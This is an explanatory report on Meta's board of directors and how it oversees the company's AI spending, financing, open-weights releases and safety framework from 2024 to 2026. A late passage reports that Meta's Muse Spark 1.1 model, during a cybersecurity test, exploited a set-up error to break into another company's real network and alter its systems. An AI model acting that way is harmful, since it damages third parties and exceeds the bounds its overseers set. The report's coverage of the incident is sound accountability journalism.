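# Meta's board of directors and its oversight of AI strategy, 2024–2026

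## Who sits on Meta's board and what power it has

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the world's largest spenders on artificial intelligence (AI). Mark Zuckerberg, who founded it in 2004, is its chief executive and the chairman of its board. He is also its controlling shareholder, with enough votes to elect every director himself. The board's eleven other members oversee the company, and therefore Zuckerberg, on behalf of all the shareholders.

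### What a board does and what directors owe

A company's shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive, set his pay and can dismiss him. They also approve the largest deals, propose changes to the company's charter and oversee its risks, but they do not manage the business day to day. Meta's executive officers serve at the board's discretion, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to shareholders before the May 2026 annual meeting. The full board oversees strategic risk and chief executive succession, and leaves most other subjects to committees. It met eight times in 2025.

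Because Zuckerberg chairs the board he answers to, the independent directors choose a lead independent director each year. Robert Kimmitt, a lawyer and former American ambassador to Germany, holds the post. He can call special meetings, put items on the agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement and lead sessions that management does not attend. He also takes the lead when Zuckerberg has a conflict of interest.

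Meta is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves before they decide. Under the duty of loyalty, they must act in good faith for the company and all its shareholders, rather than for themselves or the shareholder whose votes elected them. The duty of loyalty includes oversight, so directors can be liable if they knowingly ignore warning signs or never set up any way to learn of them. This is hard for a plaintiff to prove. Judges normally defer to an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, so an expensive bet on AI is not a breach just because it fails.

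A director's breach of duty harms the company first, and a shareholder who sues over one usually does so on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Meta's shareholders brought such a suit in 2018, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) announced a deal to end it. A settlement does not decide whether anyone breached a duty. NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm critical of Meta's share structure, writes in Meta's proxy statement that the suit alleged directors had failed to oversee illegal harvesting of users' data and that the settlement was for $190 million.

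### Who joined and who left

Meta gave AI as its reason for the first board appointments of the period. On 14 February 2024, Meta (2024) announced that Hock Tan and John Arnold had joined, which took the board from nine members to eleven. Tan runs Broadcom, a chip company that supplies Meta. Arnold founded an energy hedge fund and chairs Grid United, which develops long-distance power lines. Zuckerberg said their "deep expertise in silicon and energy infrastructure" would help as Meta worked on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Sheryl Sandberg, Zuckerberg's former chief operating officer, was still a director that February but left the board later in the year.

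On 6 January 2025 Meta announced three more directors. Dana White is chief executive of the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), a mixed martial arts business. John Elkann runs Exor, the Agnelli family's investment company, and chairs Ferrari and the carmaker Stellantis. Charlie Songhurst, a technology start-up investor and former head of corporate strategy at Microsoft, had served on Meta's outside advisory group. Zuckerberg said the three would help with AI, wearable devices and "the future of human connection". Meta's later proxy statement lists all three as directors since 2024, so they seem to have been elected shortly before the announcement.

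Patrick Collison and Dina Powell McCormick joined the board on 15 April 2025, bringing it to fifteen members. Collison, another member of the advisory group, is co-founder and chief executive of the payments company Stripe. Powell McCormick spent sixteen years at Goldman Sachs and served as deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first administration. In the statement released by Meta (2025), Zuckerberg cited their experience supporting businesses and entrepreneurs, and this time he did not give AI as a reason.

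Powell McCormick resigned from the board on 19 December 2025 with immediate effect, after eight months as a director. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), the stock-market filing on her departure, gives no reason. In January 2026 she became Meta's president and vice chairman, and in October she also took on external affairs, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Joel Kaplan Plans 2027 Exit as Powell McCormick Adds External Affairs* (2026). Despite the title of vice chairman, she is an executive, not a director, and her job includes helping to lead Meta's work on data centres.

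Tan and Tracey Travis, an executive at Estée Lauder, left the board when their terms ended at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026. The board cut its size from fourteen seats to twelve instead of replacing them. No further change has been reported since. The table draws on Meta's proxy statement.

| Director | Main position | Director since | Committees from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chairman and chief executive, Meta | 2004 | None |
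| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | 2008 | Risk & strategy |
| Peggy Alford | Chief financial officer, eBay | 2019 | Compensation, nominating & governance (chair); audit & privacy |
| Drew Houston | Chief executive, Dropbox | 2020 | Compensation, nominating & governance |
| Nancy Killefer | Retired senior partner, McKinsey | 2020 | Audit & privacy (chair) |
| Robert Kimmitt | Senior counsel, WilmerHale (law firm) | 2020 | None |
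| Tony Xu | Chief executive, DoorDash | 2022 | Compensation, nominating & governance |
| John Arnold | Co-chair, Arnold Ventures (philanthropy) | 2024 | Risk & strategy; audit & privacy |
| John Elkann | Chief executive, Exor | 2024 | Compensation, nominating & governance |
| Charlie Songhurst | Technology investor | 2024 | Risk & strategy (chair) |
| Dana White | Chief executive, UFC | 2024 | Risk & strategy |
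| Patrick Collison | Chief executive, Stripe | 2025 | None |

Every director in the table except Zuckerberg is independent under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange. Nasdaq does not require an independent majority on the board of a company with a majority shareholder, such as Meta, but Meta has chosen to have one. Independent directors can still have considerable business ties to the company. Companies that Alford, Collison, Elkann, Houston, White and Xu help run buy advertising from Meta, and Meta pays Stripe, Dropbox and the UFC for services or sponsorship. In 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, a company in which Andreessen's firm held a stake. Alford was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation, from 2017 to 2019. The board reviewed the commercial ties and decided that none interferes with a director's judgement. A court may weigh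 such ties, and friendships, more strictly than Nasdaq does.

### Expertise or politics: the 2025 appointments

Meta said it was adding business and technology experience to prepare for the coming years of AI. Many people at the time saw the appointments as an attempt to build ties with the incoming Trump administration. White is a longtime friend of Trump and introduced him at the Republican convention in July 2024. Meta announced White's appointment two weeks before Trump's second inauguration and a day before it ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, which Republicans had attacked for years. Powell McCormick had worked in Trump's White House, and her husband, David McCormick, is a Republican senator.

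The stated case is strongest for Songhurst. He is the only one of the twelve 2026 nominees whose listed qualifications mention AI, and he and Collison had both already advised Meta. The case is weakest for White. When he joined, he called himself "a huge believer that social media and AI are the future", which shows enthusiasm rather than expertise, and Meta later described his qualifications as building brands and distributing sports and entertainment. Powell McCormick fits either account, because the finance career that Meta cited also suited her for the executive post she took within a year.

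The political explanation does little to account for the choice of Elkann, Songhurst or Collison, none of whom had a comparable tie to Trump. It rests on biographies and timing. No public record shows what the directors who recommended the five discussed, so political access as a motive remains an inference, though a reasonable one for White. A company with large regulatory interests in Washington could also have both motives for choosing the same person.

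### The committees and their share of AI

In June 2025 the board replaced its audit & risk oversight committee and its privacy & product compliance committee with an audit & privacy committee and a risk & strategy committee. The change separated compliance checks from strategy discussions, and AI now falls partly under each committee.

The audit & privacy committee oversees Meta's accounts, outside auditor, internal audit, legal compliance and transactions with insiders. It also oversees the privacy programme that Meta must run under an order of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator. Its duties extend to product compliance, which Meta says includes cybersecurity, generative AI and the well-being of young users. Killefer chairs the committee. Alford and Arnold replaced Tan and Travis in May 2026.

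The risk & strategy committee considers the company's direction in technology, product development, partnerships and new lines of business, and how to balance growth against risk. Songhurst chairs it, and Andreessen, Arnold and White are members. It met twice in the second half of 2025, while the audit & privacy committee met five times. The risk & strategy committee's duties are to review, make recommendations and oversee how management carries out policies. They do not include the power to approve or stop a project, which remains with the full board.

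The reform left the compensation, nominating & governance committee in place. Alford chairs it, and Elkann, Houston and Xu are the other members. The board may not nominate anyone as a director unless this committee has first recommended that person, which on paper is a stronger power than any the other two committees hold. The committee can therefore keep a candidate of Zuckerberg's off the board's slate, but it cannot keep a director in office against his votes, because he holds enough of them to decide the outcome.

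### How 13% of the company carries 61% of the votes

Meta has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares trade on Nasdaq and carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg holds nearly all of them. When he sells a Class B share, it turns into a Class A share, so the buyer gets one vote instead of ten.

If A is the number of all Class A shares and B the number of Zuckerberg's Class B shares, his part of the vote is approximately

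10B / (A + 10B).

On 1 April 2026, Meta had 2,196 million Class A shares, and Mark Zuckerberg held 341.8 million Class B shares. Each Class B share carries ten votes, so he had 3,418 million of 5,614 million votes, or 60.9%. Meta reports 60.8% because it also counts the few Class B shares held by others. He owned about 13.5% of the equity, which is his 341.8 million shares divided by the sum of those shares and the Class A shares.

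Figures from the autumn agree. Meta's *Information Statement* (2026) lists seven of Zuckerberg's holding companies with 315.8 million Class B shares and 56.1% of the vote. At ten votes per share, they have 3.16 billion votes, which implies a total of about 5.6 billion. Zuckerberg also has shares outside these companies. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) puts his whole stake at about 60.6% of the votes and 13.4% of the equity, which implies about 341 million Class B shares. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) gives the same percentages, rounded.

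Under the same formula, Zuckerberg has exactly half the votes when 10B equals A, which makes B one eleventh of all the shares. He can therefore control Meta with anything above roughly 9.1% of the equity. On the April figures, he could sell about 110 million Class B shares, almost a third of his holding, before losing his majority. If he sold nothing, Meta could issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, more than half as many as exist now, before he lost it. Share buybacks increase his voting power because they shrink A. According to Gerut, they helped lift his part of the vote from 53.7% in 2013 to its present level.

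All of Meta's directors face election every year, so Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes, can replace the entire board at any annual meeting. Because the directors' terms aren't staggered, Delaware law also lets him remove them between meetings. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them and have their successors reappoint him. Directors would become much harder to remove if Zuckerberg lost his majority. Once the Class B shares fell below half of the total vote, directors would automatically move to staggered three-year terms, and only the board could fill vacancies.

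Zuckerberg cannot change Meta's charter by vote alone, because the board must propose an amendment before shareholders can approve it. In October 2026, the board adopted an amendment to create non-voting Class C shares, and Zuckerberg's holding companies then approved it in writing, without a shareholder meeting. Directors can block such a change by refusing to propose it for as long as they keep their seats, but whether they would refuse can't be predicted from the vote count.

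### What the other shareholders want

Investors have repeatedly asked Meta to give up this structure. In a proposal on the ballot in both 2025 and 2026, NorthStar asks the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. In a second proposal, the Treasurer of Illinois and a Schroders fund ask Meta to publish voting results separately for each share class. Neither proposal would bind the board even if it passed. NorthStar puts 2025 support for one vote per share at 88% of outside shareholders, and the sponsors of the second proposal calculate that a majority of outside shareholders supported theirs that year.

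At the May 2026 meeting, a proposal for one vote per share received 1.31 billion votes for and 3.65 billion against, or 26% in favour, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). A proposal for disclosure by share class received 999 million votes for and 3.96 billion against, or 20% in favour.

Meta publishes only the vote totals, so estimating other shareholders' support requires an assumption about how Zuckerberg voted. If he cast all of his 3.42 billion votes against both proposals, as the board recommended, about 85% of the other shareholders' votes supported the proposal for one vote per share, with 229 million against. About 65% supported the disclosure proposal, with 545 million against. These percentages exclude abstentions and shares whose brokers had no instructions from the owners, and they count Meta's other directors and its employees among the other shareholders.

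A harsher test counts every outside vote not cast for a proposal as a vote against it, even if the shareholder never voted. Under this test, the proposal for one vote per share still has about 60% support, but the proposal for disclosure by class drops to about 45%, so its majority is less secure.

The same subtraction applies to the election of directors. If Zuckerberg voted for every nominee, holders of about 55% of the other votes withheld their support from Elkann, who was still re-elected with 83% of the total. Alford, who chairs the committee on which Elkann sits, lost about 44% of the other votes, and Zuckerberg lost about 21%. The filing contains no reasons for the withheld votes. Investors who dislike unequal voting rights often withhold votes from directors responsible for governance, which may explain part of the opposition. Elkann had also missed more than a quarter of his meetings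 in 2025, but so had White, who lost only about 28%.

NorthStar argues that a chief executive whom the other owners cannot remove has less reason to listen to them. It cites the privacy settlement, more than $2 billion in regulatory fines in 2022, and a fall in the share price in October 2025 that erased $214 billion of market value after investors became alarmed by spending on AI. These problems arose under the present structure, but they do not show that a board answerable to dispersed shareholders would have prevented them, since companies with one vote per share also pay fines and lose value.

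The board defends Meta's unequal voting rights by saying that they let directors and managers concentrate on the long term, and that independent directors already protect the other shareholders. It adds that "various studies" have found no harm to performance from such structures, but it names none of them. The long-term argument has some force for AI, where a company may spend for years before it earns anything back. But the same voting structure would also protect a mistaken plan, and the board does not explain how shareholders could distinguish one from a sound plan that needs time, or what they could do about it.

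The disagreement over disclosing vote results by share class is narrower. The board considers the figures unnecessary because Meta already publishes how many shares Zuckerberg owns. Supporters reply, in a memorandum from ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, that the request is modest and that Meta has identified no real burden in meeting it. The estimates above partly support the board's view, since anyone can subtract Zuckerberg's votes from the totals. But they depend on a guess about how he voted, which a count by class would largely remove.

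## The board and Meta's spending on AI

Meta now spends the equivalent of more than half its revenue on data centres, chips and networks, largely for AI. Its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) was about $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025.

### Spending and cash flow

In January, Meta (2026) forecast capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for 2026. Meta (2026) raised the range to $125–145 billion in April, mainly because components had become more expensive. It then raised the bottom of the range to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of the October range, about $14 billion more than in any previous quarter.

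Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after it has paid for such assets. Meta starts with its operating cash flow, then subtracts purchases of property and equipment and the principal it repays on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. From the July results that Meta (2026) published, the calculation for the second quarter is

$31.86 billion − $30.12 billion − $0.96 billion = $0.78 billion.

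| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Capital expenditure as % of revenue | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 164.5 | 39.2 | 24 | 52.1 |
| 2025 | 201.0 | 72.2 | 36 | 43.6 |
| First quarter 2026 | 56.3 | 19.8 | 35 | 12.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 60.8 | 31.1 | 51 | 0.8 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 64.6 | 34.9 | 54 | −2.1 |

The third-quarter cash deficit came from investment. Capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion on the year before, while operating cash flow rose by only about $2.8 billion. Operating profit fell by 37%, which Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) attributes to a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Meta will pay the states over about a decade, so the settlement probably explains little of the cash deficit.

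### Scale AI and the superintelligence lab

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its new lab for superintelligence, or AI that would surpass people at most intellectual tasks. Meta also recruited heavily from rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. In October, Zuckerberg told analysts that the lab had "the highest talent density in the industry" (PPC Land, *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*).

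The Scale purchase did not reduce Meta's free cash flow because a stake in another company is not property or equipment. Meta reported free cash flow of $8.5 billion for the second quarter of 2025, even though it also spent $15.1 billion that quarter on stakes in private companies, presumably almost all of it on Scale.

Kimmitt, the lead independent director, writes in the 2026 proxy statement that the board oversaw "investments in key talent and technologies". This seems to cover both the Scale deal and the hiring, but he names neither and does not say which investments the directors approved and which they only heard about. Companies ordinarily ask their boards to approve purchases as large as the Scale deal, so Meta's directors probably voted on it, though possibly late in the negotiations. In 2012, Zuckerberg negotiated the $1 billion purchase of Instagram largely alone and told the board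 when the deal was nearly done, *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the time.

The rules for stock awards are clearer, and they leave much of the hiring to management. The compensation, nominating & governance committee must itself approve the pay of executive officers. It has delegated other employees' stock awards to a subcommittee of Alford, chief financial officer Susan Li and chief legal officer C.J. Mahoney, any of whom can act alone, according to Meta. Li or Mahoney can therefore approve a star researcher's award without any director taking part. The same apparently applies to Wang, who is not among the executive officers listed in April 2026. Share-based pay across the company reached $13.7 billion in the first half of 2026, 52% more than a year earlier.

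One part of the recruitment did come before the board. Meta bought minority stakes in funds run by NFDG, the venture capital firm of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta's AI effort in 2025. Collison had an interest in one of the entities, so the board considered the investment when it assessed his independence, and found no problem. The review did not cover whether the stakes were worth buying.

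### Who borrows for the data centres

Meta is building a very large data centre, Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20% by Meta. The partners estimated that the buildings and their power and cooling systems would cost about $27 billion. Blue Owl's side raised most of its money by selling bonds to the asset manager Pimco and other investors, and Meta will rent the whole site.

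An accounting test determines whether those bonds count as Meta's debt. Meta would have to include the venture's assets and debts in its own accounts if it both directed the activities that most affect the venture's results and stood to take a significant share of its losses or gains. Meta says it does not direct those activities. Its balance sheet therefore includes its minority stake but not the bonds, even though the bondholders depend on Meta's rent for repayment. Meta records the rent as a liability only when a lease begins, and only for the years it has committed to or is reasonably certain to use.

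The first lease term is four years, with options to extend. Few investors would lend for decades against a four-year lease, so Meta guaranteed part of the site's value for the first sixteen years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta must compensate the venture, up to a cap. The structure keeps the debt off Meta's books but leaves Meta with much of the risk that it will not need the campus.

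Meta has also borrowed in its own name. It sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and raised another $24.9 billion of long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026, which brought the total to $83.7 billion.

Kimmitt's letter mentions "key strategic and financial transactions" for infrastructure, a phrase broad enough to cover both the Louisiana venture and the bonds. The audit & privacy committee's role is better documented. It reviewed the 2025 accounts with management and the outside auditor, Ernst & Young, and recommended their publication. Its members therefore saw the year's financing, but they were reviewing completed deals, not approving them. Boards often authorise bond sales in general terms and let executives settle the price and timing, so even a recorded vote might be little evidence of how closely the directors had examined a sale.

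Zuckerberg set up Meta Compute in January 2026 to plan, build and finance this capacity, with the aim of adding tens of gigawatts within the decade. Powell McCormick, who co-leads the unit, left the board in December and advised Meta before becoming the company's president. The board designates Meta's executive officers, so the directors had a formal role in her appointment, though that does not mean they set the unit's budget. She helped oversee the AI build-out as a director for most of 2025 and now runs part of it, answering to her former colleagues.

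### What "active oversight" covers

Kimmitt writes in his letter to shareholders that the board "provided active oversight of Meta's AI strategy and infrastructure initiatives". He lists the use of AI in the existing business, the development of frontier models (the most capable ones) and the expansion of infrastructure to meet growing needs, along with the talent and transactions already mentioned.

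He credits this work to the whole board, and no single committee is responsible for the cost of AI. The audit & privacy committee oversees financial risk and treasury policy, while the risk & strategy committee advises on new projects. The risk & strategy committee was formed in the same month as the Scale deal and met only twice in 2025, so any serious examination of that year's commitments probably took place in the full board.

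The letter contains no amounts or dates, and no example of a proposal that the directors changed, delayed or turned down. Kimmitt also does not describe what would lead the board to slow the spending. This last omission matters because the plans may grow noticeably from one board meeting to the next. In October 2025 Li told analysts that Meta's computing needs had grown well beyond what it had expected a quarter earlier, and the company has raised its 2026 forecast three times since January.

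There are fair reasons for some of this silence. Competitors would like to know what Meta's directors doubt, and few companies publish such discussions. Kimmitt's claim also has some support. The independent directors meet without management at every regular board meeting, and specialists brief the board in depth. Meta also spoke with more than 50 shareholders, who together own about 40% of its shares, and passed on their views, including on AI strategy and its risks. These practices make it likely that the directors are well informed, but they are weaker evidence that the directors have ever restrained the spending, and the letter does not show whether they tried.

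### A chip supplier on the audit committee

Meta's dealings with Broadcom, director Hock Tan's company, are easier to trace because Meta must disclose large payments to businesses in which its directors have an interest. Broadcom sells components to Meta and helps it design its own AI chips. Meta paid Broadcom $987 million in 2024 and about $2.3 billion in 2025.

Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, recommended withholding votes from Tan at the May 2025 annual meeting because it classed him as an affiliate of Meta and objected to his seat on the audit committee. Its *Proxy Paper* (2025) based this classification on Broadcom's importance to Meta's data centres and chip design, and warned that buying from a director's company may distort the choice of supplier. The firm did not consider the payments alone a reason to oppose his election.

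The audit & privacy committee approves transactions between Meta and its insiders, which made Tan's seat on it awkward because Broadcom was a major supplier. Meta's policy requires an interested member to step aside or the transaction to go to the compensation committee. By 2026 the audit & privacy committee had only three members, so with Tan recused, only Killefer and Travis were left to review a Broadcom contract.

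Meta's board considered the payments and decided that they did not interfere with Tan's judgement. He also met Nasdaq's definition of independence, which an executive of a supplier fails if the company's payments exceed 5% of the supplier's annual revenue. Broadcom's revenue was about $64 billion in its 2025 financial year, so Meta's payments came to less than 4%. This test measures only how far Broadcom depends on Meta, while Glass Lewis was at least as concerned with how far Meta depends on Broadcom.

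On 14 April 2026, Meta and Broadcom extended their partnership to 2029, with an initial commitment of more than one gigawatt of computing capacity, roughly the average electricity use of 750,000 American homes. Reuters' *Meta extends custom chips deal with Broadcom to power AI ambitions* (2026) reports that Tan would leave the board and instead advise Meta on its custom chips. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029* interpreted his departure as an attempt to avoid a conflict of interest, which fits the timing.

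Tan's departure removed the head of a supplier from the audit committee. He was still a director when Meta and Broadcom announced their deal, so Meta's policy required a committee to consent to it without him. The proxy statement, published two days later, lists the 2025 payments under insider transactions but not the value of the new agreement or the committee that approved it. As an adviser, Tan no longer owes Meta's shareholders a director's duty of loyalty, though he still runs Broadcom, which sells Meta the chips. His position there will no longer make Broadcom's contracts with Meta subject to the committee's consent.

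### Investors' doubts and Zuckerberg's answer

Many investors worry that Meta is building ahead of proven demand. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who wrote that investors still want to know how the spending will turn into returns for shareholders. Meta's shares had already fallen in October 2025 in response to its spending plans. On 22 October 2026, the day after the third-quarter results, the shares closed 7% lower, after rising more than 5% in late trading the evening before.

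Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, links the fall to the cost of data centres. Meta had just raised the bottom of its forecast and declined to give one for 2027, while promising to keep "investing aggressively". That explanation is plausible, but investors had other bad news as well. A New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties in a privacy case, and the company had announced its new non-voting shares. Meta was also not about to run out of money, since it still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities.

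Sceptics of Meta's AI spending can cite the metaverse as a precedent. Zuckerberg renamed the company in 2021 after this idea of shared virtual worlds, and Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and smart glasses, lost more than $80 billion from 2020 to 2025. In the first half of 2026 it lost another $8.6 billion on revenue of $833 million. Meta now plans to shift some of that investment to AI. The losses show that Zuckerberg can pursue an unprofitable idea for years with his board in place. AI will not necessarily go the same way, because Meta can use it in a business that already has billions of users, while virtual reality needed a new market.

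Zuckerberg's case for building early rests partly on that difference. On the October 2025 earnings call, he argued that if superintelligence arrives soon, Meta will have the capacity ready. If it takes longer, he said, the advertising business can use the extra computing power, and at worst Meta can pause building while it grows into the capacity it has. This may understate the downside, because chips lose value while they sit idle. Meta's depreciation, the cost of its assets losing value over time, was $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier, and that figure does not yet include most of the cost of this year's purchases.

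The advertising figures are his best evidence so far. In the third quarter of 2026 Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Daily users grew by only 3%, so Meta is earning considerably more from each. A year before, in *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025), Debra Aho Williamson of the research firm Sonata Insights called the spending "absolutely massive" but judged from similar growth that Meta's use of AI in its advertising was working.

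Better advertising tools can justify some of the computing power, but they do not show that Meta needs $135 billion of new assets in a year or that its superintelligence lab will pay for itself. Meta's totals do not separate the return on AI that selects advertisements from the return on frontier models.

Zuckerberg's voting control does not by itself explain the scale of the spending either. Otto expects technology companies to invest $790 billion in infrastructure in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure, and Phillips finds that the build-out has drained free cash flow at Meta's large competitors too. Microsoft, whose shares all carry one vote, is also spending heavily.

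## The board, the release of model weights and AI safety

After training a model, Meta can keep it on its own servers and control access, or publish its weights, the trained parameters that determine how the model behaves. Anyone may download, run and alter an open-weights model under the terms of its licence. Meta cannot recall those copies if a dangerous ability is discovered later. Meta has changed its policy on releasing weights twice since 2024, and Zuckerberg announced both changes.

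### From Llama to Muse Glimmer

Meta began publishing the weights of its Llama models in February 2023 (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). In July 2024 Zuckerberg defended the practice as "necessary for a positive AI future", arguing that it would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also had commercial reasons. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and a widely used Llama would keep it from depending on a rival's closed system. But he said on a podcast that year that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe, according to Fortune (2025).

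In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He did not say which abilities would make a model unsuitable for open release. Meta also had a commercial motive to keep its next model closed, since Llama 4 had disappointed users three months earlier and the company was spending heavily on hiring for its new lab, but Zuckerberg did not give that as a reason.

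The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in Meta's own tests it competed with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but did not beat them on every test. Meta did not release the weights. Raschka points out in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that outside developers could use the model only through Meta's own API.

On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to releasing open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model's Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify it commercially with few conditions. Training Glimmer partly on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark let Meta pass on some of that model's ability without releasing its weights. Meta also promised an open-weights version of Muse Spark 1.2 within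 weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Zuckerberg explained the return in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published that day. His safety argument is that wide access balances power. He writes that one person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to repair their systems. He also wants American open models to beat foreign ones, and complains that American labs face more restrictions on training data. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives a commercial explanation: running AI has become expensive, and business customers want models they control.

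The argument about defenders assumes that they can repair systems as fast as attackers find the holes, which is doubtful for hospitals or small firms with old software. The argument is even weaker for biological weapons. Zuckerberg concedes that there is little precedent and says that Meta and others should adjust if harmful cases emerge, but by then a company could no longer withdraw an open model. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, doubts that anyone could control superintelligence at all. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg about open models. But he told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that only Meta would gain if everyone used its models.

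### Who decided

No board vote, committee review or director's statement on any of these steps is public. Kimmitt's letter to shareholders says that the board oversaw the development of frontier models but does not say whether Meta should publish their weights.

Zuckerberg's essay suggests that the decisions were largely his. He writes that the chief executives of all frontier labs "currently have extensive authority over model releases", and that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. Meta was therefore giving its "independent board of directors" the job of approving the safety criteria for releasing models and reviewing whether each release met them.

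On paper, this is a more specific power over AI than any of the committees has, but its extent depends on details that Zuckerberg left open. The "independent board" could mean only the independent directors or the whole board, which he chairs. He does not say whether the review would come before or after a release, or whether directors could stop a model that failed. The board did not need his permission, because Delaware law already allows it to reserve such decisions for itself. The promise matters mainly as a commitment to involve the directors regularly, and he keeps the votes to replace them.

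Meta does not appear to have published any criteria since August or announced that the structure is in force. It is unclear whether the directors reviewed Muse Glimmer, which came out on the day of the promise.

### What individual directors have said

Marc Andreessen has the clearest public position of any director. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that open-source AI should spread freely and face no regulatory barriers. His venture capital firm later invested in Mistral, a French company known for open-weights models, so he also has a financial interest in the policy. He sits on the risk & strategy committee, where he can press his view, but no public evidence connects him to the decision on Glimmer.

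Patrick Collison and Charlie Songhurst seem to have taken no comparably public position on open weights. Both belonged to the advisory group that Meta set up in May 2024, along with the investor Nat Friedman and Tobi Lütke, the head of the online-shopping company Shopify. The group advised management on technology and products but had no vote. Any advice it gave on Llama remains private.

### How AI risk reaches the directors

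The board says in the proxy statement that it oversees Meta's AI data practices (the use of information to train and run models) primarily through the audit & privacy committee. That committee's remit is better suited to privacy than to judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid.

Meta handles those dangers through a published safety framework. An earlier version, the Frontier AI Framework 1.1, built on procedures that Meta's research and product teams already followed. Under that version, senior company leaders, rather than directors, decided whether a model was ready or needed more tests and safeguards. Meta has since updated the framework and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. It also promised Safety & Preparedness Reports containing its risk assessments, test results, reasons for release and remaining problems. Directors could use these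 reports to question management, whether or not they have a formal vote.

Under the new framework, Meta judged that Muse Glimmer fell below its definition of frontier AI. It rated the model's chemical and biological, cyber, and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*. Kanchwala reports in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* that Zuckerberg said Meta delayed the rollout of Muse for additional safety checks. This is evidence that safety concerns can hold up a launch at Meta, but not that the directors asked for the delay.

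Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems and changed them during a safety test in 2026. The model was supposed to work in a sandbox, a closed test environment, but a set-up error gave it access to the internet. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm it used for the test, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Irregular replied that Anthropic had already disclosed the same problem and that the model had not escaped a sandbox, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

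On this account, the model was never properly confined, so it did not break out of confinement. It still exploited a weakness in a real company's network. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August, five days before it released Glimmer. There is no public record of when the directors learned of the breach or what they did about it.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the rules, which suggests that the decision was made well below board level. Kimmitt's letter the following spring lists young people's well-being among the subjects the board oversaw, but it does not mention chatbots.

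### What California and the White House ask

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law does not assign a role to the board. The law's duties and fines apply to the company, not to individual directors.

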